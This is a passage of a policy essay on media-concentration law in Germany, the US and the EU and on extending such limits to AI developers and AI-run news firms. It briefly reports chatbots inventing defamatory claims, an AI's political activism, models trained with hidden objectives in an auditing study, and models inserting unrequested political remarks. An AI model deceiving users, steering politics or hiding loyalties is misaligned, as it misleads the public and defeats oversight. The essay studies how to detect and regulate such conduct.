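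An owner's need for favours is a poor warning sign by itself, because almost every large company wants something from the state. A legal exception for one owner is more useful because it is a dated, signed decision that outsiders can find without knowing the owner's intentions. It still doesn't prove much. Margaret Thatcher's government spared Murdoch a merger inquiry in 1981, and he never ran for office, although he gained a great deal of influence.

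An owner's move into party politics is the most visible warning sign but one of the least reliable. Five owners in the table founded, took over or announced a party, and only Berlusconi won a national election with one. Murdoch never ran for office and kept his influence for far longer than most of them.

The order of events can also be informative. Dragomir lists four mechanisms of media capture, starting with the regulator and ending with ownership, and Hungary roughly followed that order. In Russia, the big private channels changed hands in the first two years of Putin's presidency, and the Kremlin had completed all four steps by the mid-2000s. Dragomir accepts that the path varies, so an honest regulator does not guarantee that a country is safe.

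### Famous cases are a biased sample

People remember Hugenberg and Berlusconi because they reached the government, but few write books about regional publishers who wanted a favor such as a tariff, got a smaller one such as a minor tax exemption, and then retired.

This matters a lot for the table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has had 100 large media owners and ten gained serious political power. Eight of those ten had businesses that needed state favours, but so did 60 of the other 90. Needing favours would then be a weak warning sign, because only eight of the 68 owners who needed them gained power. That is about 12%, barely more than the 10% for all owners.

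The last column of the table is therefore the most important, but also the weakest, because it mostly lists well-known failures like Beaverbrook's. A fair test would start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as the 88 organisations that Kennedy and Prat found among the top three in their countries in 2017. Researchers could record which signs each owner showed that year, then check ten years later who had gained office or a favourable law. Until someone does this, the six signs are worth checking for, but nobody can put a probability on any of them.

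### Germany's limit on audience share

A concentration limit is a legal cap on how many outlets, or how much of the audience, one owner may control. Germany's applies to the audience. Meese (2025), in *Commission on Concentration in the Media authorises RTL's takeover of Sky*, explains that a private broadcaster may run any number of channels unless this gives it a dominant influence over public opinion. The law presumes such influence if:

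- the broadcaster's channels average 30% or more of the television audience over a year
- they have at least 25%, and the company also dominates a related media market
- its television channels and other media together have as much influence as a 30% television share would

A broadcaster that carries regional programmes and gives airtime to independent producers can subtract five percentage points.

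Audience share is a much better measure than Italy's old count of channels. Mediaset had about 45% of the Italian audience, which would have put it far over the German limit even after the deduction. According to Media Ownership Monitor's *Rechtliche Bestandsaufnahme*, Germany's Constitutional Court has also long held that mistakes in media policy are hard to reverse, so the authorities are supposed to act before an owner becomes too powerful.

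In January 2006, KEK, the commission that applies the audience rule, refused to approve Axel Springer's purchase of the television group ProSiebenSat.1. Springer, the publisher of Germany's best-selling newspaper, the tabloid *Bild*, had agreed to the purchase the previous August and already held around 12% of the group (ProSiebenSat.1, *Commission for Determining Concentration in the Media Sector denies clearance*, 2006).

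ProSiebenSat.1 had only 22.06% of the audience, so KEK had to rely on the combined test, converting Springer's other media into an equivalent television share and adding it to ProSiebenSat.1's. Hogan Lovells' *Court clarifies rules on cross media mergers* gives the sum as 22% plus 25%, or 47%. TNS Infratest's *Beurteilung der Rechenmethode der KEK zur Bestimmung von Meinungsmacht* (2006), an expert report for the Bavarian media regulator, puts KEK's total at just over 42%. Both figures are well above 30%, but they depend on how newspaper readers are weighted against television viewers, and there is no agreed way to do that.

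Springer gave up the purchase but went to court to have the refusal declared unlawful. In 2012 a Bavarian court agreed that KEK had overstepped its powers. Yliniva-Hoffmann (2012), in *BayVGH Upholds Axel Springer AG Complaint about P7S1 Takeover*, reports the court's view that KEK should not have counted Springer's other media at all, because the television share, about 17% after the deduction, was below 25%. The Federal Administrative Court confirmed the result in January 2014. According to Raab (2014), in *Federal Administrative Court Finds Axel Springer’s Takeover of ProSiebenSat.1 Acceptable*, it ruled that the further a broadcaster's share is below 25%, the less its other media can count against it.

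The merger between Springer and ProSiebenSat1 would have failed anyway, because the Federal Cartel Office had separately banned it on competition grounds. The Federal Supreme Court upheld that ban in June 2010 (Yliniva-Hoffmann, *BGH Confirms Ban on Merger between Springer and ProSiebenSat1*). The legal basis for Germany's best-known success in controlling media power is therefore competition law that also governs mergers in other industries.

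The 2014 ruling greatly weakened KEK, which now generally cannot consider a group's other media if its television audience share is below 20%. KEK's chairman, Georgios Gounalakis, writes in its *Jahresbericht* that since the ruling no large German television group has reached the level at which KEK may look beyond television. The same report warns that Amazon or Netflix could merge with one of these groups without any review by KEK.

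For example, KEK approved RTL's 2025 purchase of the pay-television company Sky Deutschland because the channels involved had 23.2% of the audience, or 18.2% after the deduction. KEK could not consider that RTL would also become Germany's third-largest subscription streaming service, behind Netflix and Amazon.

### The Berlusconi family buys ProSiebenSat.1

Nineteen years after KEK blocked Springer's takeover of ProSiebenSat.1, the broadcaster came under the control of MFE, the Berlusconi family's television company, which has a more famous political history than Springer. MFE, called Mediaset until the end of 2021, held 75.61% of ProSiebenSat.1 by early September 2025 (ProSiebenSat.1, 2025).

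Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, was worried at first and invited MFE's head, Pier Silvio Berlusconi, to a meeting. DW's *Berlusconi family takes over German TV group ProSiebenSat1* (2025) says the meeting cleared things up. Journalists' unions stayed concerned, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Germany* (2025). KEK had no objection, which was predictable under its rule because MFE had no other German channels and the takeover therefore didn't change ProSiebenSat.1's audience share.

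A limit on audience share applies equally to a pension fund and the family of a former prime minister. That is a weakness, but a regulator with the power to reject owners for their political connections could also reject owners the government dislikes, much as Peru used its nationality rule against Baruch Ivcher.

When MFE planned to take control of ProSiebenSat.1 in 2023, Austrian authorities feared that editors might come under commercial pressure and that programmes made for Austrian viewers might disappear. Strong newsroom statutes had protected the editors' independence until then. The Austrian Federal Competition Authority's *Merger of MFE MEDIAFOREUROPE N.V. and ProSiebenSat.1 Media SE approved* reports that the authorities cleared the plan after MFE made several commitments on plurality. Such commitments deal with what an owner does, so they are more relevant to this takeover than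 an audience count, but somebody has to keep checking the newsroom for years.

### The American cap and the Sinclair merger

American regulators mostly limited how many outlets one owner could have and how many people those outlets could reach. In 1975 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned anyone from owning both a daily newspaper and a broadcast station serving the same community, though it let most existing combinations continue. The ban forced Murdoch to sell the *New York Post* in 1988 because he also owned a television station in the city. Five years later the FCC gave him a waiver and he bought the paper back.

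The FCC dropped the ban in 2017, arguing that it prevented the agency from considering whether a particular combination might help the public. An appeals court overturned this decision in 2019, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2021 and the repeal took effect.

The national television cap had a longer history, which FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission’s Rules* (2026) sets out in detail:

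| Year | Most that one company could own nationally |
| --- | --- |
| 1941 | 3 stations |
| 1944 | 5 stations |
| 1954 | 7 stations |
| 1985 | 12 stations, reaching up to 25% of households |
| 1996 | any number, reaching up to 35% |
| 2004 | any number, reaching up to 39% |
| 2026 | no national limit |

The percentages count households in the areas a company's stations serve, whether or not anyone there watches. Only half the households served by a UHF station counted, because analogue UHF signals used to be weak. A company could therefore serve up to 78% of households and still comply. Cable channels such as Fox News didn't count, so the cap was a very rough guide to any company's attention share.

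Legal limits could still hinder a merger. Sinclair Broadcast Group, a station owner known for its conservative commentary, agreed to buy Tribune Media in 2017. The Emory Wheel, a student newspaper, quotes the political scientist Joshua McCrain's estimate that the purchase would have raised the share of households with access to a Sinclair station from 38% to 72%.

To comply with the ownership rules, Sinclair offered to sell some stations, but several proposed buyers had close ties to the company, including a car dealer who did business with its chairman. In July 2018 the FCC questioned whether Sinclair had been honest about these sales and sent the merger to a hearing. Tribune pulled out the following month. The cap contributed to the merger's failure indirectly, by helping push Sinclair into the proposed sales. Nexstar, another station group, bought Tribune in 2019 and became the largest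 owner of local stations in the country.

### What Sinclair's purchases did to local news

Opponents of the Tribune deal feared what Sinclair would do with more stations. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) examined what happened after Sinclair bought 14 stations from a smaller company, Bonten, in September 2017. It used more than 7 million news segments from over 700 stations to compare coverage before and after the sale at the 14 stations and at others that did not change hands.

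After Sinclair took over the stations, their national coverage rose by about a quarter and their slant moved significantly to the right. *Yes, Sinclair Broadcast Group does cut local news* estimates that coverage of local politics fell by roughly 10%. The stations also lost a very small share of their viewers.

Sinclair lost viewers, but its audience should have grown if it had been giving people more of what they wanted. Gentzkow and Shapiro had found that the slant of American newspapers depends much more on readers than on owners, but coverage at Sinclair's stations changed soon after the owner did. This is some of the best evidence that an owner can change the news against the audience's wishes. The study did not measure whether any votes changed as a result.

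Its findings don't apply to every large station group, though. *Media Consolidation*, a later study of local news transcripts, compares stations within the same market and finds that new owners greatly change how local the coverage is, some making it more local and others less. A cap treats all these owners alike. If the aim is to protect local news, this is a reasonable argument for reviewing each merger separately, provided the reviewers are independent.

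### The end of the cap

The FCC voted two to one on 6 August 2026 to abolish the national cap on TV broadcasters' market share. It now decides on purchases case by case (Washington Examiner, *FCC removes TV broadcasters’ market share cap*, 2026). The agency argues that the national networks can reach viewers directly online, while the cap stopped local station groups from growing to match them. The broadcasters' association NAB (2026) says the change will help stations compete and invest in journalism.

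The legal dispute is about who may change the cap. In 2003 the FCC raised it to 45%, and Congress responded by setting it at 39%. The FCC argues that Congress only told it to "modify its rules", and that an agency that can modify a rule once can do so again. Commissioner Anna Gomez replies in her dissent (Gomez, 2026) that Congress also took the 39% limit out of the FCC's regular reviews, forbade the agency to stop enforcing it, and gave companies that exceeded it two years to comply. These provisions would be strange if the FCC could abolish the limit whenever it liked. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate committee that oversees the agency, has also said he is sceptical that the cap can change without Congress.

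Unions, advocacy groups and cable companies have sued over the FCC's repeal of its national cap on TV station ownership. *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that challengers asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court in late November to suspend the repeal, and that two cable and satellite industry groups filed similar challenges in the D.C. Circuit. The FCC has scheduled a vote on its radio limits for 17 December (Jacobson, *TV Cap Lawsuits Offer Radio a Legal Preview*). A court had already struck down the FCC's rule against owning two of the four top-rated television stations in one market (TV Technology, *U.S. Appeals Court Vacates FCC’s Top-Four Station Ownership Rule*).

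Ending the cap also gives the biggest station owners more reason to seek the government's favour, which is the warning sign in the table's first row. The FCC already had to decide whether each transfer of a station's licence was in the public interest, even when the buyer was under the 39% cap, so Skydance had a reason to promise it an ombudsman for CBS News. But the cap normally ruled out the largest purchases, whatever the buyer promised, and officials now use their judgement to decide those too.

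Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, another station group, began before the repeal. President Trump endorsed it in February 2026 because he wanted more competition for what he called "the Fake News National TV Networks", as quoted in Rock 102's *FCC approves merger of local television owners Nexstar and Tegna*. In March the FCC's staff approved the purchase without a commissioners' vote. They waived the national cap and, in 21 local markets, the limit of two stations per owner, according to an FCC court filing (2026).

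The approval order stressed that Nexstar would own less than 15% of American television stations. A critical statement on the FCC's website pointed out that the company would reach more than 80% of households with a television. Both figures can be correct because the first counts stations and the second counts households, so it makes sense to check what a limit counts before considering how high it is.

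In July, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the merger opponents' appeals. Congress requires challengers to ask the full commission to review a staff decision before going to court, and the commission had not answered the opponents' request after three months. The D.C. Circuit (2026) did not think this delay justified stepping in, partly because another court was already protecting the opponents.

That court was in California, where 13 states and the satellite broadcaster DirecTV had sued under competition law. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against combining the companies, and in August found that Nexstar had violated it by appointing board members (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*). The Ninth Circuit heard an appeal over the injunction on 17 November (Jacobson, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger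 Appeal*), and the trial is set for early July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*). As with Springer, competition law has so far delayed a merger that media law did not stop.

### The European Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since 8 August 2025, attempts to set common rules for EU members. It protects newsrooms from political interference, requires safeguards for public broadcasters and makes governments and owners disclose more about state advertising and ownership. Member states must also be able to assess how a media merger would affect plurality and editorial independence. National law determines what happens to a merger that fails the assessment.

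The act has only a short record on mergers so far. KEK reviewed RTL's purchase of Sky a month after the act took effect, but German procedure did not yet take the act into account. Bavaria's media regulator then became the first authority to use the new merger test, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represented MFE. On 11 December 2025 the regulator raised no objections to MFE's takeover of ProSiebenSat.1. MFE had been due to complete its offer in mid-September, so a refusal would have meant undoing a completed takeover.

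German lawmakers have postponed the hardest part, the changes to media concentration law that the act calls for. The Rundfunkkommission's *Diskussionsentwurf* (2025), a draft treaty by the body that prepares media law for the German states, left them out. In October 2025 the Rundfunkkommission agreed that concentration law needs comprehensive reform, which should also cover companies that control how people find content. A separate part of the treaty, which has gone to Berlin's state parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, has media authorities supervise the act's other rules.

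A 2025 survey of eight EU countries, co-written by Dragomir, found that only Finland had an effectively independent media regulator and that none of the eight adequately regulated state advertising. The survey came out in the year the act took effect, so it shows what the act has to change but offers little evidence of whether it will.

Hungary should have been the act's first serious test, but Orbán's regulator ignored its duty to examine Indamedia's purchase, and voters removed his government eight months after the act took effect. The EU's older methods had not removed him either. In September 2018 the European Parliament triggered a procedure that can end in a country losing its EU voting rights. It was still open in June 2026, when CPJ asked member states to press Magyar's new government on media reform. Freezing EU funds may have been more effective, since the new government has promised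 reforms to get them released, but the freeze did not persuade Orbán to give up his media system.

### How the limits rank

Judged by how often they did what people hoped they would do, the limits come out in roughly this order:

| Limit | Best results | Failures | Quality of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping an owner before they are entrenched | Springer, 2006; Sinclair, 2018; Murdoch's second bid for Sky, 2018 | KESMA's exemption; the waivers for Nexstar | Good on whether deals went ahead, none on what they would have done to politics |
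| Surviving independent outlets | NTV's effect on the 1999 vote; new channels in Piedmont; Peru's Channel N | Germany, 1933; Russia, 2001 | Two measured effects on votes; otherwise stories |
| Rival elites | Baldwin, 1931; Magyar, 2026 | Germany's conservatives, 1933 | Stories |
| Liability | Dominion's settlement with Fox | Mostly pays for harm already done | Good on the payment, a guess on deterrence |
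| Court rulings that politicians must carry out | Few lasting ones | Italy, 1994 and 2002 | Well-documented failures |

Early action comes first because it requires the least from others. A regulator who blocks a purchase doesn't have to prove bias or take a popular channel off the air. But no one can know what Springer would have done with ProSiebenSat.1, so KEK may have prevented a danger that did not exist. The case for acting early depends mostly on how badly late action has gone. Italy's Constitutional Court first ruled against Berlusconi's third channel in 1994, and he never had to give it up.

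Independent outlets arguably rank first among the safeguards. NTV cut the Russian government party's vote by 8.9 points, and the arrival of dozens of new channels in Piedmont reduced the vote for Berlusconi's candidate by at least 5.5 points. No merger rule has comparable evidence. But a government can close an outlet, as Russia's did with NTV's successor, and viewers in Piedmont mostly wanted films from the new channels. The claim that Channel N brought down Fujimori is well documented but unproven, because he had other serious problems that year.

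The evidence that rival elites can check a media owner is weaker still. Stanley Baldwin survived two hostile newspaper owners because enough Conservatives stood by him, and Péter Magyar opposed Fidesz with inside knowledge of the party. But in Germany, conservative politicians who thought they could use Hitler put him in power. Rivals oppose an owner when it serves their interests and may then take over what the owner built, so they are not a reliable safeguard. Commercial rivals are a partial exception because the law can give them a role. DirecTV and the cable industry presumably care more about what stations charge them than about media plurality, but they have lawyers and a reason to persist.

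Liability would rank higher if more people could sue. The viewers whom Fox misled had no claim against it, and neither would a town whose station stopped reporting on the council. Berlusconi's tax conviction removed him from parliament, but prosecutors would have had no case against a more careful owner.

Courts are the least effective limit only when someone else has to act on their rulings. Italy's judges needed help from a parliament that didn't want to give it, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Vladimir Gusinsky three years after Gazprom had taken NTV. By contrast, the judge in the Nexstar case gave orders directly to the company and could check within months whether it had obeyed.

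## Applying the limits to AI systems and AI-run firms

Most limits on media owners assume that each outlet has an owner who decides, at least roughly, what it publishes. But an AI developer can shape the news in outlets it does not own, and the legal owner of an AI-run firm may never read what the firm publishes. The existing limits could still help, but regulators would have to measure something other than ownership and find out who can stop an AI system from publishing.

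### Attention share by owner and by model

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Andrea Prat argues that governments should review media mergers by attention share. Prat takes up a proposal for two parallel reviews from the Stigler Committee, a group of experts on digital platforms. The competition authority would ask, as it does now, whether customers might pay more. If the merged company's attention share passed a set threshold, a second review would assess whether one owner would have too much influence over voters. Prat does not say how high the threshold should be.

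In Prat's example, half of a country's people get all their news from one television channel, which gives it an attention share of 50%. The channel wants to buy a website with a 6.25% share. A competition authority would probably approve the deal, because a channel and a website hardly compete on price. But the merged company would have 56.25% of the country's attention, which is a good reason for a plurality review.

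Britain did something similar when Murdoch's Fox bid for Sky. The European Commission found no competition problem. British regulators then estimated Sky's attention share at about 6% and that of Murdoch's newspapers at about 3%, which together ranked third behind the BBC and the news producer ITN. They were less worried about those two, because the BBC has to be impartial and ITN's channels have separate editors. The regulators therefore considered how an organisation was run as well as its share.

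Suppose a reader gets equal shares of the day's news from four outlets, each with a different owner, and three of the owners use the same AI model to write their stories.

| Outlet | Owner | Writer | Share of the reader's attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily paper | A | Model 1 | 25% |
| Local website | B | Model 1 | 25% |
| Radio bulletin | C | Model 1 | 25% |
| Magazine | D | Human staff | 25% |

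The largest attention share is 25% if we count by owner and 75% if we count by model. Prat's simplest estimate of the vote share a source can swing is its attention share times the share of naive voters. If every voter used these four outlets and one in ten were naive, a single owner could swing at most 2.5% of the vote, and whoever controlled the model could swing up to 7.5%.

A model's share can grow without a merger. If the radio station replaced its reporters with the model, the model's share would rise from 50% to 75% with no sale for a regulator to review. Hugenberg's news agency grew the same way, by signing up customers. A limit for AI would therefore have to apply to the share itself or to large supply contracts.

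The 75% may also be too high, since a newspaper that uses a model only to correct punctuation is not under the model's control. Multiplying each outlet's share by the fraction of its coverage that the model decides would adjust for this. If human editors choose the stories and rewrite most of the text, so that the model decides only a third of what appears, the model's share falls from 75% to 25%.

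There is no agreed way to measure that third, and a court might reject a crude estimate. In 2003 the FCC tried to combine television, radio, newspapers and the internet in a single "Diversity Index". The index gave the *New York Times* and the *Staten Island Advance* the same weight in New York City, and an appeals court rejected it, partly because its assumptions were irrational.

Sahoo would go much further than a merger review. Companies whose AI systems reach a large audience would report every quarter on how much of the culture people still make and select. A sharp fall within a year would trigger an investigation, with the burden of proof on the company. New kinds of cultural AI would also need permission before release. The reports would help regulators work out shares by model. The permission requirement is harder to defend because it would let a public body decide what kinds of stories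 and companions people may have, a power Viktor Orbán's government would have welcomed.

### Labels and what they leave out

Ownership disclosure helps readers discount a slant if they can guess what the owner wants. The equivalent for AI would be to name the model, the company operating it and its instructions. Most current laws require only a notice that AI was involved. Such a notice is probably less useful, because people seem to discount a source they think is biased but not one they merely know to be a machine.

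The EU has the broadest rules. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the main duties. Chatbots must make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Developers must add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. Publishers must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

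A last-minute amendment in July changed some of the dates. It gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, confirms that this grace period has ended. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to influence how people vote, so the stricter duties for those systems are still a year away.

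A publisher can leave out the text label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), the reviewer must at least check the facts, and a second AI system doesn't count as a reviewer. If AI makes any substantive change after the review, the publisher must label the text. The publisher should also tell the public who is responsible. An AI-run firm without human editors must therefore label all its political news.

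AI-written fantasy novels need no text label, even though entertainment can have lasting political effects, as television did in Italy. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it needs no label either, because the guidelines do not treat it as published. The chatbot still has to disclose that it is AI, but nobody has to take editorial responsibility for the answer. As more people get their news this way, the labeling rule will cover less of what they read.

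American states have mostly passed laws about pictures and sound. The dates below come from Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025), Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* and ABC News' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026).

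| State | Main requirement | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | AI services with over a million monthly users must mark images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | In force since 2 August 2026, after a delay from January; large platforms follow in January 2027 |
| Utah | Platforms must show users where content came from and keep that data attached | Covers content made after 6 May 2026 |
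| Washington | Similar to California and Utah | From 1 February 2027 |
| New York | Advertisers must label AI-generated performers | In force since June 2026 |

In June, New York's legislature also passed the FAIR News Act, which would require disclaimers on news that AI has substantially or wholly generated (Manfredi, 2026, *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*). At the start of October, Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it.

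California's hidden marks come closest to identifying the source, since they must include the developer's name and the system's version. If developers marked text in the same way, researchers could run a week's news through every company's detector and estimate each model's share of attention. Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text from its model Claude, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). But a publisher who rewrites an article can weaken or remove such marks.

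None of these laws requires a publisher to reveal the instructions its model follows. xAI publishes Grok's, but an AI publisher could object to being forced to do so, as a newspaper would object to having to publish its editor's memos. A milder rule would let the publisher keep its instructions private but require it to store a dated copy of each version, which a court could demand in a dispute.

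### Who answers for an AI-run firm?

Many countries require broadcasters to hold a licence, and the regulator can examine whether the holder is fit to have one. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Ofcom revoked the British licence of the Russian state-funded channel RT because it judged the holder unfit. A similar test for an AI-run firm would need a person whose fitness the regulator could examine.

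No AI system has legal personhood, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), so the legal person is the company. Company law often requires that company to have human directors. Britain requires at least one director to be a human being, under the Companies Act section *Companies required to have at least one director* (2021). Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human. India's boards must consist "only of individuals", according to Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*

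Limited liability companies (LLCs), a more flexible American form of business, are different. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that the founders of an LLC can write an operating agreement that binds the company to an algorithm's decisions. If the human members then left, the algorithm would be running a company with no owners. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that a model American statute lets an LLC without members continue for 90 days. Another model statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the operating agreement sets, which could presumably be very long.

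Delaware may soon make this easier. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes a proposed law that would allow AI agents to manage companies, and identifies transparency as a big open question. That question matters more for a news publisher than for a company that sells shoes.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) describes a more cautious design. An AI system would run an operating company day to day, while a separate holding company would own that company, bear the ultimate liability and be able to veto its decisions or shut it down. A human with legal duties would control the holding company, so a regulator would at least have somebody to question.

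A human director can still be a figurehead. A person who signs the accounts of 500 AI-run news sites satisfies the letter of the British rule for all of them, but can't read everything they publish. In a better fit-owner test, the regulator would ask the director to stop a story, or the whole site, and measure how long it took.

California's new "No Robo Bosses Act", signed by Governor Gavin Newsom, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, say no other state has such a ban. Under the act, an AI-run newspaper in California will need a person involved in the decision to fire a reporter, but not in the decision to publish a front-page story accusing a candidate of a crime.

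### Who pays for a false story?

Companies have had little success in blaming their chatbots. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had given wrong information about fares. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California has since ruled out this argument by statute. According to a summary by Metaverse Law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

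Victims of a false story still have to prove the rest of their case. In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist a false account of embezzlement accusations against Mark Walters, an American radio host. Walters sued OpenAI, but a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the story, ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could make mistakes, and Walters could show neither negligence nor damage. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger claim. It sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers cancelled contracts after an AI-written search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

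Meta settled a similar case. Its chatbot had falsely linked Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Under the August 2025 settlement, Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. Starbuck had a legitimate complaint, but a lawsuit about one false statement gave a political activist some say in how a very widely used chatbot discusses politics.

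Meta's AI also invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York lawmakers in 2024. Two of them responded with a bill that would have made AI companies warn users about errors. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that Hochul vetoed it in November 2026, partly because it would also have covered art and fiction. Such warnings might have protected the companies as much as the public, since ChatGPT's warning counted in OpenAI's favour in Georgia.

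An AI-run publisher may also have no money. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents an argument by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank about AI systems with legal personhood, and it applies equally to ordinary companies run by AI. Such firms cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many, each with very little capital. If they all use the same model, a single defect can cause harm at all of them at once.

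Suppose somebody sets up 1,000 AI-run news sites with $10,000 each, and a fault in their model causes each site to publish a falsehood that does $1 million of damage. The victims lose $1 billion, but the sites have only $10 million between them, so the victims recover at most 1% of their losses. Ordinary insurance works badly here because insurers rely on their customers not all claiming at once. Zucca concludes that the incentives that matter most are those of the model's developer, who currently bears only a small part of the cost.

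Making AI systems legal persons would not solve this. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that a manufacturer could then tell victims to claim against a machine that owns nothing. Making developers pay would work better for people whose reputations were damaged, but it wouldn't compensate voters for being misled, any more than Dominion's settlement with Fox did.

### Firms that own the model, the feed and the content

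American authorities have separated production from distribution before. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against Hollywood's largest studios, which then had to sell their cinemas. In 1970 the FCC barred the television networks from taking a financial interest in programmes that independent producers made for them. The FCC dropped this rule in the 1990s, and a court ended the restrictions on the studios in 2020.

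Several AI developers now own both a model that generates content and a platform that ranks it. SpaceX owns Grok, which writes posts, and X, which ranks them. Google and Meta have their own models and some of the world's largest feeds. Such a company could favour its own model's output without telling anyone. Deezer keeps AI-made songs out of its recommendations, but it might have been slower to do so if it had owned the model that made them.

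Seipp (2023), in *Media Concentration Law*, argues that media concentration law needs rethinking because control over how news is produced, distributed and consumed has shifted towards digital platforms. According to a summary on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, Lina Khan, who later led the US Federal Trade Commission, proposed breaking up some companies that operate at several stages of digital advertising. She also proposed banning certain business models for companies that run essential channels for speech.

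Separating the production of content from its distribution would work better for feeds than for chatbots. A government could order X to sell Grok, or to rank Grok's posts by the same rules as everyone else's. But a chatbot writes an answer and delivers it in the same step, so the two can't be separated. A more practical rule for chatbots might require popular apps to let users choose which company's model answers them, though most would probably keep the default.

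### The developers' own rules

Some developers have written their own rules on political content. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people of every political view. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. It should also avoid influencing people in any way it would not be comfortable disclosing.

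OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The 2025 versions forbid the company's models from steering users to advance the models' own agenda. They also forbid the models from pursuing goals they weren't assigned, such as avoiding shutdown, accumulating resources or raising revenue for OpenAI, which comes close to banning AI systems from seeking influence.

These documents resemble a newspaper's editorial code, and the companies that wrote them can rewrite them. Both companies also let business customers change some of the defaults. They have little choice, because a speechwriter who uses AI needs one-sided text. Training also does not reliably produce the behaviour the documents describe, as Claude's period of activism on the radio suggests.

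Outsiders can at least test the results. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought most models leaned left on many of the questions, and telling a model to be neutral reduced that impression. Anthropic has published a different test, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests for the same help from opposite political sides. A model fails if it writes a full essay for one side and makes excuses to the other.

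Neither test would catch a model that treated both parties fairly but favoured politicians who wanted to give AI systems, or the model's developer, more authority. Testers could look for this bias by describing the same scandal to the model twice, once at its developer and once at a rival company, and comparing the answers. They could do the same with bills that would restrict AI and bills that would restrict some other industry.

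A hidden loyalty is harder to find, because a model might act on it only in rare situations. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could talk to the model but not examine its inner workings or training data. Regulators and journalists usually have the same limited access as the fourth team, so requiring tests for hidden loyalties would achieve little unless the testers also got better access.

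### Warning signs one could measure

The six warning signs from the history of media owners all have rough equivalents for AI.

| Warning sign | What to measure | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wider business needs state favours | The developer's government contracts and pending approvals, and whether its model's answers about the officials involved change | Almost every large developer has some |
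| Control of supply that rivals depend on | Attention share by model, and how long outlets would need to switch to another | Outlets may not reveal which model they use |
| A legal exception for one company | Waivers from AI rules and merger reviews | A waiver says little about what the company will do |
| State money follows loyalty | Which AI products the government buys, compared with what private firms buy | Governments have some unusual needs |
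| Removal of critics | Departures of staff who test for slant, and outside testers who lose access | People leave for many reasons |
| A move into party politics | The company's political spending, and how often its model promotes a candidate without being asked | Rare behaviour is easy to miss |

A small test can miss political remarks that a model makes rarely but that still reach many people. Suppose a model slips an unrequested political remark into one conversation in a thousand. A tester who reads 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of seeing none. At 100 million conversations a day, the model would make about 100,000 such remarks. A thorough search would need tens of thousands of test conversations, and other software would have to read them.

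An AI-run firm's records are more informative than the articles it publishes. An auditor could list the accounts the AI system opened, the money it spent and the officials it contacted, then check which of these its task required. A radio station has to buy music, but it has no obvious reason to start writing to the minister who regulates it. Human managers also lobby and overspend, so the auditor would need to compare the firm with similar ones run by people to know what is unusual.

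### Where the comparison with media owners fails

Hearst needed editors, and each editor was a different person who could refuse or resign. Copies of one AI model have the same dispositions. If ten outlets use the same model, whoever controls it can silence all ten with one change, so a government that wanted them silenced would need only one bargain. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges a related problem, that Claude's copies make highly correlated choices and so repeat the same mistakes. The similarity also helps investigators, because tests on one copy reveal a good deal about the others.

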